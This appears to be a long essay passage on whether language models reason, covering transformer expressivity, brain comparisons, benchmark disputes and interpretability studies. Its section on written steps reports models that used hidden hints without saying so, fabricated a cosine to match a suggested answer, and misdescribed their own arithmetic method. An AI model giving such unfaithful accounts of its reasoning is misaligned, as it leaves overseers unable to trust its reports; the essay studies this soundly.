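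Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved several of the main results, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the field. The answer depends on how many tokens the transformer may write first, relative to the length n of its input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
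|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the cups problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by such a power |
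| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The result for a transformer that writes no intermediate tokens follows from its fixed number of layers. A circuit of simple gates can imitate each layer, and joining these circuits gives one whose depth doesn't grow with the input. In the results for longer chains, the transformer uses its written text as memory. It writes down each step of another machine's work, then uses attention to find the entries it needs.

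These results are easy to overstate. Nobody has proved that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰, though most theorists think it does. Some of the proofs assume an idealised kind of attention and show that suitable weights exist, without showing that training would find them. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length, so a transformer might still handle long inputs of a fixed length. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so a transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, as the team did with the numbers, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds, which might well fit into 96 layers.

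Still, the limit seems to matter in practice. When researchers in 2021 trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer school maths problems without writing any steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites this result and finds that a chain of thought helps on problems that need long serial computation but not on shallow ones.

It is unclear how much serial depth philosophy needs. Reaching the question of whether a friend could serve a criminal's sentence took only a few transitions, and these results don't rule out a transformer producing it without a chain of thought. If judging an objection takes similarly few steps, that would help explain why Cooper and colleagues found that extended thinking hardly improved the models' judgements. A long argument in which each step depends on the previous one is more likely to need a chain of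 thought.

Serial depth gives the separation claim only limited support. A transformer that answers at once can do only limited reasoning in the thin sense, but 96 layers are plenty for a short argument. Anyone defending the stronger version of the claim would have to show that those layers contain no intermediate steps of the relevant kind.

### Comparing the model with the brain

The table compares a transformer on its own with a human brain, and lists what developers have added to reduce the differences.

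| Feature | Human brain | Transformer alone | What 2026 systems add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Activity circulates in loops | One pass per token, with a loop only through the text | Long chains of thought, which reduce the difference |
| Working memory | A few items at a time | The whole context window, word for word | Longer windows, which increase the difference |
| Lasting memory | Experience keeps changing the connections | Fixed weights after training | Saved notes and files, which partly reduce it |
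| Learning method | Mostly local changes between neurons | An algorithm that adjusts all the weights to reduce a penalty | Reinforcement learning, which reduces it slightly |
| Language met | Millions of words a year | Hundreds of billions of words or more | Even more text, which increases it |
| Body and senses | Constant perception and movement | Text only | Images, sound and control of software, which partly reduce it |
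| Goals | Needs and interests of one's own | None beyond what training has instilled | Tasks pursued over many steps, which partly reduce it |

Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a text one word at a time and updated an internal state as they went, which made training slow. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence so that the network could process all the words of a training text in parallel. The brain's visual system is recurrent, with many connections running back from later areas to earlier ones, so people can keep working on what they see without saying anything.

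Future models may get such loops back. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that send internal results through the same layers repeatedly without turning them into words. Another kind of model drafts many tokens at once and revises them in several rounds. For one of these, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the upper limit on hidden serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model. But if people can read the drafts between rounds, the limit is only 1.1 times as high. An argument that models can't reason because they lack internal loops would therefore not apply to some designs.

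Psychologists often estimate that people can hold about four items in working memory at once. GPT-3's context window, the text it can take into account, was 2,048 tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens, or nearly 200,000 English words, as an example of a present limit. Having that much text in context may be more like having a book open at every page than like holding words in mind. This should help a model notice that a claim on page 300 contradicts one on page 12, though a large window doesn't guarantee that it will.

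A model with fixed weights can still use new information. GPT-3, for example, could use an invented word in a sentence after reading a single definition. Saved notes can restore the definition after it leaves the context window, but they are a weak substitute for practice. Ten years of answering objections usually makes a philosopher better at it, but rereading notes on ten years of objections doesn't change a model's weights.

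Language models learn from far more language than people do. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that a young American child hears around 6 million words a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. A child would need 37,500 years to hear that many. Millière and Buckner note that this difference makes the models a poor guide to how children learn grammar. The amount of training text also makes it harder to tell whether a model's argument is new or whether something like it appeared in that text.

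The lack of a body matters more for some subjects than for others. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary in that language, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that many terms don't get their meaning from objects anyone can point to. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the term through its connections with energy, friction and work. If this is right, a model without senses is at less of a disadvantage with validity or justice than with pain. Pictures reduce the disadvantage for words like "whale", but they don't give a model the lived experience that some readers want from a philosopher.

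Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition, but somebody else usually sets their goals. A person may return to the problem of free will for years because it bothers her, while a model normally takes it up when someone asks. This affects which questions get asked, but a philosopher can still reason about a question her supervisor gave her.

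### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more ambitious structural argument in 1988, long before transformers existed. It applies to neural networks in general:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts consist of reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.
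3. A neural network has connections of various strengths between units, but no such parts built in.
4. So either a network fails to explain why thought is systematic, or it succeeds only by implementing a system of structured symbols.

Inference seems to be systematic too. Someone who can conclude "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can also conclude it from "it is cold, wet and windy". It would be very strange for a person to be able to make only one of these inferences, but a network that had learned each case separately might.

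Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network could be trained to handle both sentences about Jerry and Paul. They object that nothing in the design guarantees this, so the network's success would be an accident of training. If a network did implement a symbol system, they would deny that it offered a new theory of the mind. But it could still reason, so only a failure to be systematic would support the premise that language models don't reason.

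In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni compared how well a small transformer and 25 people could learn a tiny invented language whose instructions stood for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle, for example, and "fep" meant that the preceding word's circle should appear three times. After studying 14 examples, the people had to produce the circles for new combinations, and they were right 80.7% of the time. The transformer got 82.4% on the same test. It had trained on many other invented languages in which the words had different meanings, so it couldn't have memorised the meanings and had to work them out from the examples.

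The closeness of the two scores is less impressive because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers. Critics have also found that the network fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned. It can't handle more repetitions than its training examples contained, and its performance depends on which words are paired with which meanings. The critics conclude that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching and doesn't follow rules.

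Millière and Buckner think the dispute is partly about whether the standard should be an ideal symbol system or actual people, who got almost a fifth of the answers wrong. They seem right about the scores, but this doesn't explain all the failures, since a person who understands "three times" would presumably have no trouble with "five times".

Results from other tests are also mixed. Ordinary transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence patterns. In one set of tests, they failed almost completely at building deeper patterns than they had seen, but they improved considerably after researchers removed misleading regularities from the training data. Together, these results show that a transformer can behave fairly systematically without built-in symbols, but not that any particular language model does so when it writes about free will.

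### Language and reasoning in the brain

Evidence from neuroscience bears on a separate question, whether fluent writing is a sign of reasoning. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by finding which parts of the brain respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. They then scan the person doing other tasks. The language areas respond strongly to speech and writing, but little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or consider what somebody else believes, which activate other brain networks instead.

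Brain damage can show whether an area is necessary for a task, which a scan can't. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar to brain damage. The men struggled greatly to tell who did what to whom in sentences like "The boy chased the girl". But they could calculate, including with brackets, and they treated 12 − 5 and 5 − 12 as different problems. They could use order and structure in arithmetic after losing the ability to use them in sentences.

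Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this evidence to language models in 2024. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They argued that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence but were much less consistent in functional competence. A system with excellent English and little ability to reason could therefore write a fluent essay on free will.

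The distinction is useful, but the evidence from the brain doesn't show that a language model has only language ability. Text records the results of people's reasoning as well as their grammar. Being able to work out the last line of a proof helps a model predict it, so training on text could produce some ability to reason. A transformer also doesn't have to keep language and reasoning in separate places. Mahowald and colleagues drew their conclusion about functional competence from models that are now old, and newer ones need their own tests.

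In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild uses language models to argue that language itself is a powerful medium of thought. He observes that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. He thinks this is because language leaves out so much detail, which makes it easier to work out what follows. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes as text, hardly more than half a minute of very poor video does.

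Fedorenko and colleagues can accept this about machines, since a transformer may depend on words in a way that a brain doesn't. Their evidence also doesn't show whether language helped people develop their abilities. Varley's patients had spoken normally for decades before their injuries, and may have learned arithmetic partly through words. A model's dependence on language is therefore a real difference from an adult brain, but it is a poor reason to deny that the model reasons. If Rothschild is right, language is part of what makes the model's reasoning possible.

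### From "built differently" to "does not reason"

All these differences tempt people to argue like this:

1. Human reasoning depends on a certain structure, such as loops, a body or separate networks for language and thought.
2. Language models lack that structure.
3. So language models do not reason.

The conclusion follows only if all reasoning requires that structure, but premise 1 is only about people. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain. Philosophers call this idea multiple realizability, because different physical structures can realise the same mental state. An octopus has more than half of its neurons in its arms, and its last common ancestor with us lived over 500 million years ago. These differences alone don't show that it can't solve problems. To find out whether it can, people have to watch it attempt a task,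 such as opening a jar.

The AI researcher Reuben Cohn-Gordon goes further in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*. He uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and departments and then asks where the university is, wrongly expecting it to be another building. Cohn-Gordon thinks critics make the same mistake if they look for real understanding behind a system's intelligent behaviour. He thinks ChatGPT understood what people asked it, though perhaps less skilfully than a person would.

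This is hard to accept for reasoning, which in either sense depends partly on how a system reaches its answer. Block's lookup table could behave as intelligently as a system that reasons, without reasoning itself. Multiple realizability allows the process to run on different materials and in different arrangements, but a system still has to carry it out, and multiple realizability doesn't show that every structure can.

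Some structures also rule out some processes. If most theorists are right about TC⁰, no transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists without writing something down. This is a better kind of structural argument because it identifies a task and gives a reason the design can't perform it. Pointing out that a language model has no body doesn't yet show why it couldn't work through an argument about free will. A critic would have to say which step needs a body and why text or pictures couldn't take its place.

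Systems with very different structures can reason in the thin sense, including a shop till. Fewer kinds of system may be able to reason in the full sense. Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and he thought that thinking, like wetness, depends on what a thing is made of. If taking premises to support a conclusion requires consciousness, and consciousness requires living tissue, no language model can reason in the full sense. But both conditions are controversial, and we can't establish either from a transformer's architecture.

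The structural differences weaken one common reason for thinking that models reason. If a student writes a good new argument in an exam, her teacher can be fairly sure that she reasoned, because she has no other likely way of producing it. A language model was trained on billions of pages, which may give it another way to produce the same argument. The argument is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning when it comes from a model, even if the model did reason. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether it did.

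## Experiments on whether language models reason

To test whether a language model reasons, researchers usually change the problem, the text the model writes before it answers, or the activity inside the network, and see how the answer changes. A right answer to a fixed question may come from memory, but memory is a much less likely explanation if the answer changes in the right way whenever the question does.

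### School maths with different numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. Developers have long used it to compare models, so some of its problems may have ended up in the models' training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A pupil who understood the original problem could solve every version by the same steps.

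Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions of the problems, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. The drop for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had been trained on the original problems. They also thought the models imitated steps from their training text rather than reasoning logically.

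Part of their case is that each model's score varied a lot between sets of 100 new questions. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but chance could produce a gap of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The models' lower average scores on the new questions are better evidence than this variation.

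A harder test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's accuracy, by up to 65%, and worked examples in the prompt mostly didn't help.

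People make similar mistakes. In 1979, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer from the two numbers. They could reason, but school had taught them to use every number in a maths problem. A model trained on school problems is exposed to many more examples of this pattern than a pupil is.

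The kiwi answer is also weak evidence against reasoning in the thin sense, because o1-mini's mistaken 83 for Sunday carries through to its total. It is somewhat better evidence against reasoning in the full sense, because it is hard to believe that anyone would conclude from a kiwi's small size that it doesn't count. The words "but five of them" probably triggered a subtraction. These models are two years old, however, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

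### The Tower of Hanoi and the crowded boat

In June 2025, Apple researchers started a much louder dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made gradually harder, and used a program to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

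Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. But the accuracy of every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero once a puzzle was hard enough, which for the Tower of Hanoi meant seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. On the easiest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well or better.

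Giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. This is surprising, since following a procedure should be much easier than finding one. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Random slips at a constant rate don't explain this well, because a model that slipped on one move in 40 would complete a 31-move solution less than half the time, and Claude nearly always completed it.

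Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen would have listed it as first author if the preprint server had allowed it. But Lawsen noticed the most damaging mistake, which concerned another of the puzzles. That puzzle requires actors and their agents to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. It has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers included such cases and counted every one as a failure by the model.

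Lawsen also argued that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but cut their long lists of moves short. Several models nearly always wrote a correct computer program for solving it with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials to be sure. This reply seems weak, because that program appears in many textbooks. The length of the answer also doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy very well. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but most models collapsed before nine.

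In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings but kept their conclusion. The models had already begun to fail with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. The researchers suggested that the training data might have contained few examples of this puzzle, which would explain why Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the other puzzle but only four in this one.

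A later replication gives some support to both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long list. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The large number of pairs adds little difficulty, because the same steps can be repeated until everyone is across: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work and it had to search for one.

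The models may still have reasoned on the puzzles they solved, since someone who loses her place after 40 moves may have reasoned well until then. But the results do count against the idea that the models reliably followed a general procedure. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before its 50th move with 12, and a person applying the same rule to both would have no reason to fail sooner on the larger stack.

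### Rewording a moral question

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the many studies that have found mistakes like these. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: those that come from the models' design or training, weaknesses in a particular field, and answers that change when somebody alters an unimportant detail. It leaves open whether the models reason in a human-like way.

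The experiments' findings on moral questions matter most for philosophy. Models often contradict their moral judgements when someone rewords a question slightly or asks it in another language. If a model condemns a lie in one wording and excuses it in another, its verdict depends on something other than the reasons it gives. The order of the information and the framing of a question can also change a model's answer, as they can a person's.

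A survey that collects failures can't show how often models fail, and many of the studies Song and colleagues cite are of models that are now old. Even if models are often inconsistent in this way, they could still write an illuminating text. A philosopher who gets opposite answers to the same question might learn something from comparing the arguments for each.

### Games without instructions

Newer models do far better on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games in which a player sees a grid and has to try actions to find out what they do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a model uses compared with a human baseline, not only on how many games it solves.

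On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the Standard harness. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

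Even a score of 62.7% makes it implausible that such models can only repeat solutions they have seen, because these games are new and ARC Prize doesn't publish the ones it used for the score. Astra also wrote notes in an algebra-like notation that it invented as it played. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for changing two mechanisms in a certain order. If Astra's later moves depended on such notes, it reasoned in the thin sense.

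An experiment by OpenAI gives some evidence that a model's earlier reasoning helps with later steps. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI let the model keep this reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. One would expect this if the later steps used the earlier ones. But the old harness had also cut off the oldest moves and observations, and OpenAI published no separate figures for the two changes, so some of the gain may have come from remembering the game.

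Astra's results with different amounts of thinking are harder to interpret. It scored 96.7% on the harness that suited it with its reasoning setting at "none", so it apparently needed little separate thinking to play well. But it may still have worked in steps, because it could build on its earlier moves and compute a good deal within each token.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra's results proof of human-level general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI has since released newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra appears in the late November edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of AI models, but that ranking reflects which answers users prefer and doesn't test reasoning.

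### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought can look like excellent reasoning and have nothing to do with the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another put the answer in the data accompanying the question.

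The researchers then picked out the cases in which a model switched to the answer that the hint suggested. The hint was the only difference between the two prompts, so it very probably caused the switch. The use of the hint appeared in Claude's chain of thought in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left this out (about 2,000 tokens) than when they included it (about 1,400), so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

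Suppose a model writes half a page about acids and concludes that the answer to a chemistry question is A, but would have concluded B if the professor had favoured B. The model then did not get its answer from the argument it wrote. It may still have reasoned in the thin sense without writing it down, perhaps by inferring from the professor's opinion that A was likely to be correct. The experiment shows that the text is an unreliable record of how the model got its answer.

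In most of the hint cases, the real cause of the model's answer was something it had left out of its chain of thought. This also undermines a natural argument that models reason in the full sense. When a model writes that one fact supports another and then draws the conclusion, readers tend to assume that it drew the conclusion for that reason. People give false reasons for their opinions too, but we have other grounds for thinking that people reason, while for a model the chain of thought is often the main evidence.

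The hints were very easy to use, however. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried more complicated hints. When a model couldn't use a hint without writing out some steps, its chain of thought nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Written steps therefore seem more trustworthy when a problem requires them, as a long philosophical argument might.

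A more direct test alters the chain of thought itself. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to its answer. Cutting the chain changed the answer less than a tenth of the time on some sets of questions, but more than half of the time on a set of algebra problems. So the same model may reason through its text on one subject but write text that has little effect on its answer on another, and nobody has good grounds for assuming which it does in philosophy.

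Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University went further in 2025 by training some models on steps that made no sense. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze. One group learned from correct solutions alone. A second group also learned from a record of how a standard search program had explored the maze, which served as a chain of thought. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

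Training on the correct records helped a great deal, but training on the swapped records helped about as much. On mazes of an unfamiliar kind, the models trained on swapped records did better than those trained on correct ones. A model could therefore write an account of a different maze and still solve the one it was given. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search before a correct path.

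Millière and Buckner contrast this with someone writing out a proof, who relies on each line to derive the next. The swapped steps may have helped by giving the network more computation before it answered, or by changing what it learned during training, but they could not have helped by describing the maze correctly. In either case, the written text was not thin reasoning about the maze, although the network may have done some internally.

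This result shows only that meaningless steps can help. The models were tiny and trained only on mazes, while a general language model has learned from billions of sentences in which the steps do matter. Still, the result means that a model's doing better with a chain of thought than without one is not enough to establish that it reasons.

### Turning Texas into California

The remaining place to look is inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A single unit in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

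1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using millions of "features", only a few of which are active at once.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature. One group responded to Texas, for example, and another was active when the model was about to name a capital.
3. They traced which features activated which others while the model answered a prompt. This gave them a hypothesis about how it got the answer.
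4. They returned to the original model, turned some of the features up or down, and checked whether the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted.

Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without a chain of thought. A trace of its internal computation suggested that it had gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, rather than using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. To test this, the researchers turned down the Texas features and put in the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", and when they put in the Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta".

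Changing the state in the intermediate step made the model name the new state's capital. Its answer therefore depended on the content of that step, which makes this reasoning in the thin sense, and it took place within a single token. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot fully explain this result, but it may have contributed, since the trace also contained a more direct path between the two.

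The Dallas experiment makes the stronger version of the separation claim, that an output can be illuminating even if its producer took no intermediate steps, harder to defend. The easiest defense would be an illuminating answer that a model gave without a chain of thought, but the absence of written steps is no longer a good reason to think that the model took none. The experiment doesn't affect the weaker version, because replacing one U.S. state with another doesn't show whether the model took one thing to support another.

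The second experiment tested whether the model plans a rhyme in advance or looks for one when it reaches the end of the line. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers weakened those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

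The researchers changed the model's activity only at the line break, so the effect on the last word had to come from something the model had computed there. In a test with 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. This shows that the model doesn't always improvise word by word. The same ability could help or harm an essay. A model might choose an objection first and build up to it clearly, or choose a conclusion first and fill in whatever premises sound right.

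The model sometimes works backward from an answer it has been given. The researchers asked it for a calculation that ended by multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5 and rounding down, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Its written steps derive the answer from the cosine, but inside the network the 0.8 came from the 4 in the prompt.

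A third experiment compared how the model added 36 and 59 with how it described doing so. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, in the low nineties. Another computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school and not the one the model had learned to use.

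A philosopher who asks a model how it found an objection should give its reply very little weight, because the reply may well describe how a philosopher would have found the objection. The sum is still reasoning in the thin sense, since its last step depended on the results of the earlier ones and the answer was correct.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts they describe are short and come from those successes. A philosophical essay runs to thousands of tokens, and nobody has traced one in this way.

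### General rules and a shared workspace

A model might go from Dallas to Texas to Austin by using particular facts and not a general rule. Millière and Buckner describe better evidence that a model can learn rules, from a small transformer trained on simple programs. A program might set a to 7, b to a and c to b, and the transformer would have to give the value of c. Researchers changed the transformer's internal activity and found that it had learned to follow such chains whatever the letters and numbers were. It had used shallow shortcuts early in training and learned the general method later.

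The evidence for ordinary language models is more mixed. They seem to have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it. Consider this argument:

1. All roses are flowers.
2. Some flowers fade quickly.
3. So some roses fade quickly.

The argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. People often accept arguments like this when they find the conclusion believable, and the psychologist Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. This could be a handicap in philosophy, where many of the best arguments have conclusions that hardly anyone believes. A model that judged Zeno's paradoxes by their conclusions would dismiss them without finding their flaws.

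In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported representations in a language model that work like a global workspace. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a thought becomes conscious when the workspace makes it available to all of them. Millière and Buckner note that most philosophers and scientists who had considered the matter thought that transformers lacked such a workspace.

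A workspace would matter for reasoning even if it had nothing to do with consciousness, because it would let a system use one intermediate result for many purposes. Getting "Sacramento" by exchanging Texas for California would show that a model has a workspace only if the same exchange also changed its answers about the state's governor, neighbours and coastline. If only the capital changed, the model would be closer to the boy on the beach who thinks "mammal" whenever he hears "whale". Even a workspace would not establish reasoning in the full sense, because a premise can be available to every part of a system without the system taking it to support a conclusion.

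### From puzzles to philosophical arguments

These results are hard to apply to philosophical arguments because errors are easier to detect in the tasks. A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible in less structured fields. A player who misunderstands the rules of ARC-AGI-3 soon finds out because the game does something unexpected, while a philosopher who misunderstands free will gets no such signal. Astra's success therefore shows that a model can form and correct hypotheses when it gets feedback, but not that it can do so without any.

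The failures don't transfer straightforwardly to philosophy either. A model that loses track after 40 moves may still be able to follow an objection with four steps. The results on rewording and believable conclusions are closer to philosophy, since they concern judgements about reasons. The internal evidence shows that a network can use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin". It could presumably use one claim about promises to reach another in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does.

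An experiment could test this directly, and it could test both premises of the separation claim on the same texts. Take the position that breaking a promise is wrong only because it harms the person to whom one made it. Suppose a model writes this chain of thought before objecting to it:

1. A man promises his dying neighbour that he will look after her garden.
2. Nothing can harm her after her death.
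3. It still seems wrong for him to let the garden go to ruin.
4. So harm to her can't be the only thing that makes it wrong to break the promise.

The researchers would first show the finished objection, along with several hundred others, to philosophers who work on the subject. The philosophers would say which objections taught them something and what they learned. Only those objections would go on to the next stage, because a result about objections that taught them nothing wouldn't bear on illumination.

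The researchers would then replace step 2 with the claim that ignoring a dead woman's wishes does harm her, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If step 2 mattered, the model should drop the garden case and look for another, such as a promise to someone who has forgotten it and would be better off if it were broken. A second group of philosophers would write down in advance what should happen for each objection. As a control, the researchers would also reword step 2 without changing its claim, which should not change the substance of the model's continuation.

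Suppose 80% of the objections change as predicted when the researchers alter a step's meaning, and 10% change in substance when they alter only its wording. The illuminating objections would then mostly depend on the content of their written steps, and the models would have reasoned in the thin sense. If the first share were no higher than the second, the content of the written steps would not matter, at least for these objections.

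Even then, the stronger version of the claim would need one more test. Researchers would have to ask the model for its objection without a chain of thought, then look inside the network for something that served as step 2 and change it, as Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's representation of Texas. If they found nothing, that would support the stronger version, but only weakly as long as their tools explain only a minority of short prompts.

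Testing for reasoning in the full sense would be harder, because philosophers disagree about what taking a premise to support a conclusion consists in. The researchers could start by looking for activity that occurs whenever a model treats one statement as a reason for another, whatever the statements are about. They could then reduce this activity while leaving both statements in place. If the model still accepted that nothing could harm the dead neighbour, but no longer used this against the position on promises, they would have found activity that performs at least part of the function of taking a premise to support a conclusion.

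## How people reach insights without deliberate reasoning

Many people report that good ideas came to them suddenly, without any reasoning they were aware of, and experiments show that people are often wrong about where their ideas came from. This evidence makes it less obvious that people reach philosophical insights by reasoning, which critics of machine philosophy often take for granted.

### Poincaré's omnibus

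The best-known report comes from Henri Poincaré's *L’Invention Mathématique*, a 1908 essay on how mathematicians make discoveries. Around 1880, Poincaré was studying what he called Fuchsian functions. A sine wave is unchanged by a shift of one full period, and a Fuchsian function is likewise unchanged by a family of more complicated transformations. Poincaré spent about two weeks trying to prove that no such functions existed. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had established that a class of them did exist. He then deliberately worked out how to write the functions as a quotient of two series, by analogy with functions he already knew.

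Soon afterwards Poincaré forgot about his mathematics while on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it came to him that his transformations were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines does not hold. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. He felt certain of it, carried on with a conversation, and checked it after he got home.

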